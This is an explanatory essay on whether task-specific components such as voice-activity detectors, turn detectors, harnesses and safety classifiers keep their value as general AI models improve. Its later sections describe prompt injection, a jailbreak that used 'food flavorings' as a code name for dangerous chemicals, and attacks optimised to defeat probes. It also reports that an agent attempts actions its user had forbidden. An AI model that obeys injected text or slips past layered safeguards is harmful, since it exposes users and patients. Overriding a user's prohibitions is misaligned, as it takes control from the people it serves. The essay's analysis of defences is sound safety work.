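# Do task-specific external components keep their value as general-purpose AI models improve?

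## What external components do, and how their value is measured

General-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large models trained on broad data and used for many tasks. Most products built on these models also include external components, which are parts that engineers build and run separately to do one job each, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests or a detector that tells when a person has stopped speaking. People who build these products disagree about whether the components will keep their value as models improve. Some expect absorption, in which the general-purpose model takes over a component's job and engineers can remove the component. They often cite the "bitter lesson", the AI researcher Rich Sutton's claim that general methods overtake specialised designs when given more computing power. Others expect some components, especially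 safety filters, to keep their value or become more valuable.

### Inside a voice assistant

A telephone assistant contains most of the external components whose value is in dispute. In *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) build a hospital receptionist step by step. A speech recogniser turns the caller's audio into text, a language model writes an answer, and a synthesiser reads the answer out. Engineers call this chain a cascade. The receptionist can also check a doctor's free hours, book and cancel appointments, and look up patients and doctors.

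The receptionist uses a voice-activity detector (VAD), which continuously detects whether an audio signal contains speech, to know when to listen. Qiu and colleagues use Silero VAD, a 2-megabyte model that processes 32 milliseconds of audio in less than one millisecond on an ordinary processor. Together AI, a company that hosts models for developers, says its own VAD computes a probability of speech for each short frame of audio, counts the frames above a set threshold as speech, and groups them into segments. Without a VAD, something else, such as a button the caller presses, must signal that the caller has begun to talk or is talking over the receptionist. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, some of the company's transcription models run without turn detection, and the developer's application must then mark the end of each stretch of audio itself.

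End-of-turn detection decides when a speaker has finished and the system may answer. Qiu and colleagues use a timer, so the assistant starts to prepare its reply after 700 milliseconds of silence. A caller who says "I'd like to see Dr Lopez on" and then stops to look at a diary gets an answer to half a sentence. Other detectors also use the caller's words. OpenAI offers one that estimates whether the caller has finished and waits longer after a trailing "uhhm". *UAF* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four states: a complete utterance, an incomplete one, a demand to stop, and a brief "uh-huh" that should not silence the assistant. If engineers remove the word-based detector, the assistant can still rely on the timer, but without either it has no rule for when to speak. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, by the OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026), explains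 that such detectors can cut the user off by guessing too soon or make the assistant feel sluggish by guessing too late.

A safety classifier labels a request, a response or an action as allowed or not allowed. It may be a guard model, which is a language model, usually small, that developers have fine-tuned for this work. It may also be a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer). At the hospital, it would check what the caller asks and what the assistant is about to say. OpenAI runs such checks during conversations on GPT-Live, its voice system for ChatGPT. If they detect potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). OpenAI also had its testers attack GPT-Live without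 these checks, to see how well the caution the model learned in training held up alone. "Guardrail" is the broader term for any check outside the main model that can block, change or escalate its inputs, outputs or actions.

The harness books the appointment. It is the software around an agent's model that supplies tools, context, planning and checks, and some papers call it a scaffold. A language model only produces text, so to book Tuesday at ten it writes a structured request that names the tool, the doctor and the hour. The harness runs the request, adds the result to the text the model reads next, and lets the model continue. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes this loop. In *What makes a harness a harness*, de Macedo (2026) considers what is left when each element is removed. Without the loop, the model answers once and stops. Without tools, it cannot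 act on anything outside its own text, so the receptionist could promise Tuesday at ten while the hospital's calendar stays empty. Without context management, old results fill the context and displace useful ones. Without control mechanisms, nobody can tell whether a booking the model reports was actually made.

Definitions of the harness vary in breadth. de Macedo counts guardrails as part of it, and the popular formula "agent = model + harness" includes everything except the model. When assessing value, it is safer to consider the safety classifier separately from the rest of the harness, because the value of a list of tools and the value of a check on dangerous requests may change quite differently as models improve.

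### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A VAD, an end-of-turn detector and a safety classifier all turn a score into a yes or a no, and all of them can err in two ways. The miss rate is the share of true cases that the detector fails to flag. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags wrongly. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the hospital line takes 10,000 requests in a month, and that 200 of them are harmful: callers fishing for another patient's records, say. The safety classifier sorts them like this:

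| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 196 |
| Let through | 20 | 9,604 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 |

The miss rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%. The false-alarm rate is 196 out of 9,800, or 2%. Even so, more than half of the 376 flags fall on innocent callers, because innocent callers are so much more common. Many papers report recall and precision instead of these two rates. Recall is 100% minus the miss rate, so 90% in the table. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 48%. Readers can't calculate the false-alarm rate from precision without also knowing how many harmless cases there were.

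Both rates depend on the decision threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a case. Changing the threshold trades one kind of error for the other without making the classifier better or worse. For example, if the hospital raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the same classifier might catch 150 harmful requests and wrongly flag 49 harmless ones, which raises its miss rate to 25% and lowers its false-alarm rate to 0.5%.

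VAD settings vary widely in practice. OpenAI's guide gives an example configuration with a threshold of 0.5 and half a second of silence, while the test system in *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) uses 0.4 and two seconds. Together AI suggests a threshold of 0.01 for telephone audio, because poor sound quality lowers all the speech probabilities. A detector may therefore do badly in a comparison only because its threshold was wrong for the recordings. Some false alarms have another cause. A VAD that correctly detects human speech will also respond to a voice elsewhere in the room, and the assistant then stops to listen although nobody is talking to it (*The Voice on the Line*, 2026).

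### Three questions about one component

People who argue about whether a component is "still needed" tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether it adds anything to the current model, whether the general-purpose model could do the same job if asked, and whether the component is worth what it costs to run.

The value a component adds is its marginal gain, which is the model's performance with the component minus its performance without it. Suppose the hospital's language model, working alone, declines 190 of the 200 harmful requests and complies with the other 10. The classifier, working alone, catches 180 of the 200, or 90%. It may catch a smaller share of the 10 that the model misses, because those are likely to be well disguised. If it catches six of them, the system stops 196 harmful requests and the score rises from 95% to 98%, a marginal gain of 3 percentage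 points. This gain can't be calculated from the classifier's own 90% score.

Suppose the engineers now switch the classifier off and instead call the language model a second time for each request, with the hospital's policy in the prompt and an instruction to answer "allowed" or "not allowed". If this second call flags the same six disguised requests and raises the same 196 false alarms, the general-purpose model can do the classifier's job. The classifier did add 3 points to the original system, because that system never prompted the model to do this check, but the hospital could manage without the classifier.

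Accuracy tests alone can't settle whether the classifier is worth its cost, because that also depends on how much a bad answer costs the hospital. If the classifier costs a hundredth of a cent per request and the second call to the large model costs 0.4 cents, the monthly bills are $1 and $40, so the hospital has a reason to keep the classifier even though the second call could replace it. But the hospital must also count the false alarms. If the model alone would have served all 196 callers who were wrongly flagged, and staff now have to ring each of them back at $2 a call, the classifier really costs $393 a month. In return, it prevents six bad answers. The classifier loses money if each bad answer would have cost the hospital a $20 apology, but it saves far more than it costs if each would have cost $5,000 because a patient's record had leaked.

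In voice systems, delay matters as well as price. The receptionist in the Salesforce tutorial by Qiu and colleagues starts speaking about three quarters of a second after the caller's turn, and its language model takes roughly 300 milliseconds of that to produce the first word of text. A second call to the model would add a similar delay unless it ran in parallel. Prices are hard to compare because they rarely cover the same work. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for *GPT-Live 1*, with the backend model extra, while Silero VAD needs very little processor time. But the $0.05 covers the whole conversation, not just the decision when to speak.

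A coding agent can't run without a harness, so *Beyond the Model* (2026) measures a harness's marginal gain by subtracting the score under a minimal harness from the score under a fuller one. The gain can be zero or negative. *SWE-Serve* (2026) reports that two leading models did no better, or did worse, in their makers' own harnesses than in a minimal one. Small gains should also be compared with the variation between repeated runs, because they may be due to chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found that swapping one harness for another changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same harness.

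### Substitutes and complements

A marginal gain is specific to one model at one time, and the dispute is about how it changes as models improve. In economists' terms, a component is a substitute for model quality if its marginal gain falls as the model improves, and a complement if it rises.

OpenAI's GPT-Live illustrates both a substitute and a complement. Its voice model is full-duplex, so it listens and speaks at the same time, and it controls when it talks. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, concludes that this makes it unnecessary to guess whether the speaker has finished. The turn detector, which made that guess, was a substitute, and the model now does its job, at least on the live audio path. (Uberti and Malkani mention that ChatGPT's display of the conversation and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems still work on separate turns,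 so a server has to reconstruct them.) The link through which the voice model passes hard questions to a stronger model is a complement, because it becomes more valuable each time a newer model replaces the stronger one. The stronger model was GPT-5.5 at launch, and OpenAI plans to replace it with newer ones as it releases them (*Introducing GPT‑Live*, 2026).

A single component can both give a model access to something it needs and correct its mistakes. Without access to the calendar, a hospital's AI receptionist can't book any appointments, however good its model is. With access, a weak model might complete 40 bookings in 100 and a strong one 90, so the access adds more than twice as many bookings with the strong model. The same harness may also contain a rule that repairs badly formatted requests, which might rescue 15 bookings for the weak model but only one for the strong. Asking whether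 the harness as a whole matters less with a better model therefore averages over two parts whose values change in opposite directions.

### Points gained and errors removed

There is an arithmetical trap in all this. Near a perfect score, every component looks like a substitute, because few points are left to gain. The usual remedy is to ask what share of the remaining errors the component removes:

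share of errors removed = (error rate without the component − error rate with it) ÷ error rate without it

In the hospital example, the classifier cuts the error rate on harmful requests from 5% to 2%, so it removes 3 ÷ 5, or 60%, of the remaining errors. Equivalently, the marginal gain in points is the error rate without the component times the share removed. If the classifier stays equally effective, removing 60% of errors whichever model it is used with, the gain is 12 points with a weak model that fails on 20% of harmful requests, 3 points with the present model, and 0.6 points with a better model that fails on 1%.

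*SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the software company LangChain improved the harness without changing the model, and task completion rose from 52.8% to 66.5%. This gain of 13.7 points means the improved harness removed 29% of the failures. If a harness removed the same share of failures from a model that already completed 90% of tasks, the gain would be less than 3 points.

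Neither measure is the right one for every purpose. If the hospital keeps receiving 200 harmful requests a month and each failure does the same damage as before, then a classifier that gains 0.6 points really is worth less than one that gains 12. The damage it prevents is a product:

damage prevented = harmful requests × error rate without the component × share of errors removed × damage per error

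A better model lowers the second factor. Other factors may well rise if the hospital then routes ten times as many calls through the model, or lets it change prescriptions as well as appointments. A shrinking gain in points is therefore weak evidence that a safety component is losing its value, and a steady share of errors removed is equally weak evidence that the component is keeping its value.

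The share of errors removed also becomes hard to measure as the model improves, which is when it matters most. If the better model fails on only two of 200 test requests, a classifier that adds no errors can score only 0%, 50% or 100%, and catching one error by chance raises its score by 50 percentage points.

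## The case that general models will take over the components' work

The expectation that general-purpose models will absorb external components owes much to a two-page essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods, those that can use ever more computing power, have proved the most effective "by a large margin". He was writing about how researchers should spend their time. Product builders have since applied his argument to the components around a model, where it has somewhat less support.

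### Sutton's essay

Sutton's explanation starts with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades, a trend he treats as a broad form of Moore's law. A researcher limited to today's computers has few ways to improve a program other than building in human knowledge of the subject. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others.

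His first example is chess. The program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search through enormous numbers of possible continuations. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game, and they took the result badly. Go followed the same course 20 years later, when programs combined search with self-play, in which a program learns to estimate which positions lead to a win by playing against itself.

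In the 1970s, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, but they lost to hidden Markov models, which were statistical and did much more computation. Deep learning has since relied even less on built-in knowledge and used even more computation. Early vision researchers programmed their systems to look for edges, cylinders or hand-designed image features. Modern neural networks build in only convolution (applying one small filter across the whole image) and a few invariances, and they perform much better.

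Sutton sees the same sequence each time. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps at first and satisfies them. Then the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge starts to hold back progress. Eventually a breakthrough comes from people who took the opposite approach of scaling up search and learning.

He gives several reasons why knowledge that once helped can become an obstacle. Encoding it takes time away from work on methods that scale. Researchers become committed to the approach they have invested in. The encoded knowledge also complicates the system, which makes extra computation harder to exploit. Underlying these reasons is his view that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so nobody will ever finish writing them down. He concludes that researchers should build in only the methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

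### From research to products

Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, applies the essay to products. He said on a podcast in February 2026, according to a transcript on the site Versolexis, that his team has a framed copy on the wall. He summarizes its lesson as that a more general model will always beat a more specific one, and advises, "Never bet against the model." He estimates that scaffolding, his word for what engineers build around the model, improves performance by perhaps 10–20%, and that the next model then wipes out the gain. In his view, a team can either build the scaffolding and later rebuild it, or wait a few months and get the improvement from a new model. He therefore counts scaffolding as technical debt, the programmers' term for work that someone will have to redo.

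In another interview that month, also transcribed by Versolexis, Cherny told developers not to fine-tune tiny models for everything or force a model through a fixed sequence of steps, and to design for the model they expect to have in six months. Developers make many guard models by fine-tuning tiny models. Engineers at the finance company Ramp also refuse to build for today's model, according to Anthropic's *Q&A* with them. Anthropic sells general-purpose models, so Cherny has a commercial interest in this advice, but he also sees more of what new models make redundant than most people do.

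The most detailed application comes from the blogger dyb, a practitioner who does not sell models. *The Bitter Lesson for Harness Builders* describes dyb's three years of work on a personal harness with structured task descriptions, specialised agents, memory categories and session templates. Each part helped at first but became a constraint as the models improved, and dyb had to keep updating it by hand. The blogger now deletes a fifth of the standing instructions every month and restores only those that prove essential. This is one person's account, and it includes no measurements.

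Put together, these statements amount to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A component contains its designers' assumptions about how to do a job.
2. General-purpose models improve as developers give them more computing power and data.
3. Once the model is good enough, the assumptions hold the whole system back.
4. Therefore the component loses its value, and engineers should remove it or never build it.

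Suppose engineers write a rule that makes the hospital's telephone assistant keep waiting when a caller's last word is a preposition. The rule correctly keeps the assistant quiet after "I'd like to see Dr Lopez on". A year later, the engineers install a speech model that can tell from intonation whether the caller has finished. The rule still makes the assistant wait after "That's the appointment I'm calling about", even though the caller has finished, so deleting the rule would now improve the service.

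### General methods and general-purpose models

Cherny's summary replaces Sutton's word "method" with "model", which changes the claim. Sutton compares ways of building a system, and several of the winning systems in his examples could do only one job. The 1997 chess program played chess, and the hidden Markov models in the DARPA competition recognised speech. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar point about MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, which its developers had to train separately for each game. Sutton replied that the idea behind it was "totally general" and that its developers had not aimed to build a single agent for all the games. A general method can therefore produce a narrow system, and Sutton's essay gives no direct reason to expect one large model to beat several small ones.

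This matters most for safety classifiers. An engineer who writes a list of forbidden words is in the position of the chess experts. An engineer who trains a classifier on a large collection of labelled requests is using learning, one of the two techniques that Sutton says scale with computation. A guard model starts out as a language model, so it also benefits from much of the general training that made larger models good. Most components mix written and learned parts:

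| Component | What engineers write | What the component learns from data |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | The whole list | Nothing |
| Silence timer | The number of milliseconds | Nothing |
| Trained safety classifier | The categories and the threshold | How to recognise each category |
| Guard model | The policy and the threshold | Language in general, then the policy's application |

Sutton's history is a good reason to bet against the first two rows. It says much less about the last two.

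People who expect general models to take over this work can reply that every component contains some assumptions that people wrote in. Somebody decided that requests fall into certain categories, or that a conversation consists of turns, and Sutton warns against building in simple ways of thinking about a complex world. A general-purpose model that learns the whole job can do without such divisions, just as GPT-Live does without turns in live audio. Broad training may help too. Cherny says that much of Claude's training outside coding also improved its coding, and a small model trained for one job has less scope for such transfer.

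The reply is strong where engineers introduced a division for their own convenience, as they did with turns, but weaker where the division comes from outside the system. A hospital decides who may see a patient's record, and a model can't learn that decision from any amount of data unless the hospital supplies it. Even dyb exempts regulatory compliance from deletion, because people must follow those rules exactly. But this exemption protects only the written policy, since the hospital could put the same text in the large model's prompt and switch off the separate classifier.

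Michael Nielsen, a writer who describes himself as a non-expert outsider to the field, objects more broadly that nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator, and that it seems unfair to exclude such programs by saying they aren't AI. He quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. By that test, learning is suited to judging whether a request is malicious or whether a caller has finished speaking, but ordinary code should check that a doctor has no other appointment at ten, and a better language model is no reason to replace that code.

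### Sutton's doubts about language models

General-purpose models have improved very quickly, by Cherny's account. He said in February 2026 that a year earlier Claude Sonnet 3.5 could work for about 30 seconds before going off course, while Claude Opus 4.6 could run unattended for 20 or 30 minutes. By July he was describing a task that had been running for over two weeks, according to The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter*. These are a vendor's anecdotes, so they are poor evidence of how much the models have improved, but there is little doubt that they have. It is less clear that Sutton's essay gives a reason to expect the improvement to continue.

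When Patel said that people use the essay to justify scaling up language models, Sutton called it an interesting question whether these models are a case of his lesson at all. He said they clearly use massive computation and will keep benefiting from it "up to the limits of the Internet". But they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to do much better and scale further. If that happens, language models will be another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

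Sutton's reason is that a language model gets no feedback in normal operation on whether its answers are right, so it can't go on learning from its work. As he describes it, the model learns what a person did in some situation and imitates it. In reinforcement learning, a field he helped found, a system acts, sees what happens and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Patel objected that developers can start with a language model and train it further by reinforcement, and he cited models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning, whereas a system has to learn about the empirical world by acting in it. He granted that starting from human knowledge needn't be a mistake in principle, but said it had always been one in practice, and he speculated that people get locked into the approach.

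Sutton's doubts don't show that external components will keep their value. A future system that learned on the job might take over more of them than a language model can, since it could pick up the habits of one hospital's callers without anyone writing them down. But his doubts do mean that his history alone can't support a forecast about today's models. When Patel asked whether the lesson would hold once machines match human intelligence, Sutton called it an empirical observation about one period of 70 years that needn't apply to the next 70. Anyone who expects the next Claude or GPT to make a component redundant has to argue from the recent record of those models.

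### When help turns into hindrance

The best evidence that old assumptions become constraints comes from Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions that the harness gives the model before the user types anything. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), team members Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar say they cut the prompt by 80% for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Worked examples had helped earlier models, but the newer ones found more inventive solutions without them. An instruction to verify every change to a user interface was right about nine times in ten but wasteful when the user wanted to change one word. Willison also quotes OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6, which reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of the company's internal coding tests and cut the text processed by 41–66%.

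Older Claude models still get the full prompt. The same instructions can therefore help a weaker model and hurt a stronger one, while the argument only needs the benefit to shrink as models improve. However, both companies are reporting on their own products, and a system prompt is closer to pure hand-written advice than almost anything else in a harness, so the result may not extend to other components.

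The team removed Claude Code's special tools for searching files because the model can do the same searches through bash, the general command line. It kept a dedicated tool for editing files, although the model could also edit them through the command line. Wu explained that this tool lets the program show the user each change and ask for approval. Its value therefore depends on whether anyone still checks the changes, and Wu thinks that people who no longer approve each edit could do without it.

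A safety classifier can hold a better model back through false alarms, although it doesn't tell the model how to work as an outdated instruction does. If the hospital's old classifier still blocks 196 harmless requests a month, those callers will get no answer however good the model becomes. As the model improves, the classifier will eventually cause most of the system's remaining errors on harmless calls unless the engineers retrain it or raise its threshold.

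### How long a component has to last

Nielsen's main complaint about the essay is that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. His example is the 1997 chess match won by IBM's Deep Blue. The machine examined up to roughly 200 million positions a second, but it judged them by about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. Its developers considered one of these features, the value of a rook behind a pawn that can capture another pawn, critically important in the second game. AlphaZero later learned chess from the rules alone. Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 computers, though he says this is only a guess. The built-in knowledge helped Deep Blue win the match, even though it later became obsolete.

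A component is worth building for a product if it pays for itself before a new model makes it redundant. Suppose a rule that repairs failed bookings costs the hospital $6,000 to develop and saves $2,000 a month. If a new model replaces the rule after six months, the hospital is $6,000 ahead. If the model arrives after two months, the hospital has lost $2,000. LangChain's improved harness moved the company's agent from outside the top 30 to the top five on a test of command-line tasks, according to course slides from UT Austin. A company competing for customers that month would have had reason to want that improvement, even if a later model might score as well without the harness. Beckett (2026) argues on his blog that Google keeps losing ground in coding agents because of its harness, not the quality of its models.

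Cherny answers that waiting is often cheaper than building, and that a company that designs for today's model will lose to one that designed for the next. Falling prices strengthen his case. In the earlier hospital example, running the small classifier cost $39 a month less than running the large model a second time for every request. If computing becomes ten times cheaper, that saving shrinks to $3.90. It returns to $39 if the hospital also handles ten times as many calls.

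Yet Cherny's own team still builds scaffolding. He says it has rewritten Claude Code repeatedly and that no part of the program is more than about six months old, which suggests that short-lived components were worth having while they lasted. It is also hard to predict when a component will become unnecessary, even for people at the company that trains the model. In the February podcast, Cherny said that Claude Code's plan mode, which tells the model to plan before it writes any code, might be unnecessary within a month, and that he was using it in about 80% of his sessions. He also said that a year earlier he would have expected the product's text-only interface to last only three months. A team that stops building whenever someone expects a better model may go a long time without a working product.

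### Performance and assurance

In Sutton's examples, researchers measured overall performance, such as games won or words recognised. The buyer of a safety component wants assurance, or grounds for confidence, that a particular failure won't happen even when someone is trying to cause it. A high average doesn't provide this. If the hospital's model answers 99.9% of requests properly but fails every time a request uses one odd phrasing, an attacker who finds that phrasing can use it on every patient's record.

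The two aims are diverging in Anthropic's products. The team that cut the system prompt by 80% also runs auto mode, a feature that approves or blocks the agent's actions so that users don't have to confirm each one. Whenever Claude tries to use a tool, a separate classifier built on the company's Sonnet model examines the action together with the user's instructions. Shihipar told Willison that the classifier often stops Claude from doing something he had forbidden, which Claude attempts because it is so eager to help. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer reports that safety work accounted for most of the engineering complexity in Cowork, a version of the agent for people who don't program. That work included classifiers, a virtual machine (a sealed-off simulated computer in which the agent runs) and protection against accidental file deletion.

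Cherny also wants outside checks on ordinary work. Daring Fireball's *Boris Cherny on Trying to Get Claude Code to Rewrite the Claude App* (2026) quotes him as saying that giving Claude a way to verify its work is probably the most important thing people fail to get right. In one project, the check was to run the old and new versions of an app side by side and compare them pixel by pixel, which gives evidence of success that doesn't depend on the model's own report.

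Those who expect general-purpose models to take over the components' work have two good replies. The first is that these models are taking over the checking as well. Auto mode uses a general-purpose model to replace many of the approvals that users used to give by hand. Wu says it doesn't catch everything but, for the main risks, leaves far less danger than an average human reviewer would. She made that comparison before Anthropic had published the evaluations behind it. Even if she is right that a general-purpose model does this well, it has replaced the small classifier, but the check is still needed and remains a separate part with its own instructions that someone has to build, test and pay for.

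The other reply is that the main model needs less protection as it improves. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file for an agent to read and obey. Cherny says that a year ago the model would have followed such instructions. In a July 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he calls Claude Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". If this continues, a classifier that catches injected instructions will have fewer of the model's mistakes to correct. But Cherny's claim compares Opus 5 with earlier Claude models and doesn't show how often attacks still succeed. According to The AI Corner, the model's own resistance is one of three layers in the defence he describes. Anthropic still runs a classifier that reads the model's internal activity for signs of an injection, and another that checks all the traffic.

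## The case that external safeguards keep their value

Defenders of external safeguards can accept Cherny's claim that each new Claude model is harder to trick than the last. They argue that a separate safeguard has merits that a better model can't supply. It makes different mistakes from the model and doesn't rely on the model's judgement. Its owner can adjust it without changing the model. It also costs little and adds little delay. These arguments are partly independent, so an engineer who rejects one may still accept another, but each faces a serious objection.

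### Different mistakes

Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 5% of them. If the classifier is no more likely to miss the requests that the model gets wrong than any others, 0.1% of harmful requests (5% of 2%) get through both, a twentyfold reduction in failures. Security engineers call this layering of safeguards defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if layers fail independently, an attack's chance of passing them all is the product of their separate miss rates. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If they always failed on the same occasions, they would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would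 add no protection.

Real safeguards fall somewhere in between. If the model complies with 200 out of 10,000 harmful requests and the classifier misses 500 (5%), about 10 get past both when the failures are independent. But if the classifier misses half of the requests that the model gets wrong, 100 (1%) get past both. The classifier's benefit then falls from twentyfold to twofold, although neither the model nor the classifier has become less accurate.

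Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship for two layers that see the same input:

share that gets through = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is the failure rate of the first layer (the model's 2%), p₂ is that of the second (the classifier's 5%), and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is zero if the failures are independent. These two failure rates give the following results:

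| Correlation | Share of the model's failures that the classifier misses | Harmful requests that get through | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% | 20 times |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.4% | 5 times |
| 0.3 | 50% | 1% | 2 times |
| 0.62 (the maximum) | 100% | 2% | None |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which most researchers would call weak, destroys three quarters of the twentyfold reduction.

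A guard model's failures will probably correlate somewhat with those of the model it protects, because a well-disguised request is likely to get past both and the two learn from much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them. If safety errors follow the same pattern, a guard model and the model it protects will fail together more often as both improve.

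Kim and colleagues' finding may not apply to safeguards. They measured whether two models that both err give the same wrong answer, not how often both err, and a classifier that lets a harmful request through can be wrong in only one way. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran a more relevant test on 560 agent actions that a safeguard ought to block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When one of those judges was paired with a list of 174 fixed text patterns, only 1.3% got past both, which is about what independent errors would produce.

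A language model worked better when paired with a fixed list of patterns than with a second language model, even though Sutton's reasoning implies that such a list should become obsolete before any other component. Yang doesn't claim to have proved that the list and the model judges fail independently. The list also missed more than half of the dangerous actions in a set of mainly cloud-computing tasks, which it wasn't designed to cover. Still, the result suggests that engineers who want a second check that makes different errors from the first should look for a different kind of mechanism, and that buying a second model from another company may not help much.

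Defenders of external safeguards answer the correlation objection by saying that a smaller benefit is still a benefit. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer reduces the number of successful attacks whenever it blocks anything the first lets through. A hospital that halves the number of leaked patient records has done something worthwhile, even if its engineers had hoped to divide it by 20. The reply is weaker against a determined attacker, who will look for requests on which both layers fail. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran such attacks against seven safeguards and couldn't show that any pair failed in usefully different ways. The error argument therefore supports keeping a classifier, but not multiplying the two miss rates and reporting the product as a measure of the system's safety.

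### A check outside the model's own judgement

An average failure rate such as 2% can hide conversations in which the model's judgement is wrong throughout, for example after a successful prompt injection. Asking the model whether its next action is acceptable then relies on the same faulty judgement. In those conversations its failure rate is close to 100%, however good its average is, so almost anything an outside check catches is a failure the model would have missed. Some security researchers therefore design checks on the assumption that an attacker already controls the agent, and Yang tests checks in that setting.

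A model may not detect its own errors, even when no one is attacking it. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audits a language model that runs on people's own devices and finds that no easily computed signal from a single answer distinguishes its confident errors from its correct answers. Asking the same question several times and comparing the answers did help, but this multiplies the computation needed. The audit covers one model and uses public benchmark questions rather than harmful requests, so it is weak evidence about how well Claude or GPT can judge a dangerous action. It does show that self-checking can require extra computation. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) identifies the corresponding advantage of an external check in Anthropic's auto mode, whose classifier can block a bad action even when the acting model has detected nothing wrong.

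Critics answer that a separate classifier may judge less well than the main model. The main model has the whole conversation and a broad understanding of the world, while a small classifier may have learned little more than which words tend to appear in attacks. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes this objection to classifiers trained to recognise injected instructions. It cites experiments in which a single word associated with attacks raised the rate of false refusals by up to 50%, and accuracy on harmless tasks fell by up to 40% when the topic was new to the defence. The paper's explanation is that an instruction is dangerous because of where it came from and whether its sender had any authority, which the words alone don't show. For example, "Send me the file" could be a request from the user or an attack in an email.

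If that explanation is right, the classifier fails because it lacks information that engineers could give it. The harness can tell the check whether a sentence came from the caller or from a web page. In some cases ordinary code is enough. The hospital's software can look up whether the logged-in user may open a patient's record, without guessing anyone's intentions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a gain from giving more context to the classifiers that guard Claude against requests for help with weapons. The old system judged questions and answers separately, so an attacker could get Claude to use "food flavorings" as a code name for dangerous chemicals, and the answer looked innocent by itself. A new classifier that reads the answer together with the question cut successful attacks by human testers by more than half.

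A check isn't independent just because it runs in a separate program. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* warns that an outside checker can repeat the first model's errors, whereas the first model might avoid them if given fresh information from an independent source. Suppose the hospital's assistant reports that it has booked Dr Lopez for Tuesday at ten. Having the assistant look at the calendar again is a better check than having a second model read only this report. The argument from outside judgement is therefore strongest for checks that use evidence the main model can't have distorted.

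Probes are an awkward case because they read the main model's activations, so they depend on how that model represents a request, though not on what it decides to do. Anthropic says these internal states are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the final answer, and that its probe and its external classifier catch different things. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna, a small open model, the best probe was good at telling ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones, but it blocked none of the prompts that an attacker had optimised against it. Both findings may be right, because anyone can download Vicuna and compute what a probe on it would report, while people who attack Claude from outside can't see its activations.

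### Separate control

When developers train a refusal into a model, it applies to every user. To change it, the developers have to retrain the model and check that nothing else has changed. A business that rents a closed model may not be able to retrain it. The hospital can change its classifier's threshold in an afternoon. It can also set a looser threshold for its pharmacists than for callers, because pharmacists have good reasons to ask which doses are lethal. Some AI companies now do something similar, offering one model with different safeguards to different customers.

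Businesses also need rules that no AI company would build into a model for everyone. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a paper by researchers at the bank JPMorgan Chase, gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that must never offer financial advice, even if the advice would be polite and accurate. The paper describes how the researchers trained small models to enforce such rules. One language model invented queries that break the rule. Another tried to distinguish them from real queries and explained its reasoning, which the first used to make its queries more realistic. A model with about a billion parameters then learned from a mixture of real harmless queries and invented rule-breaking ones.

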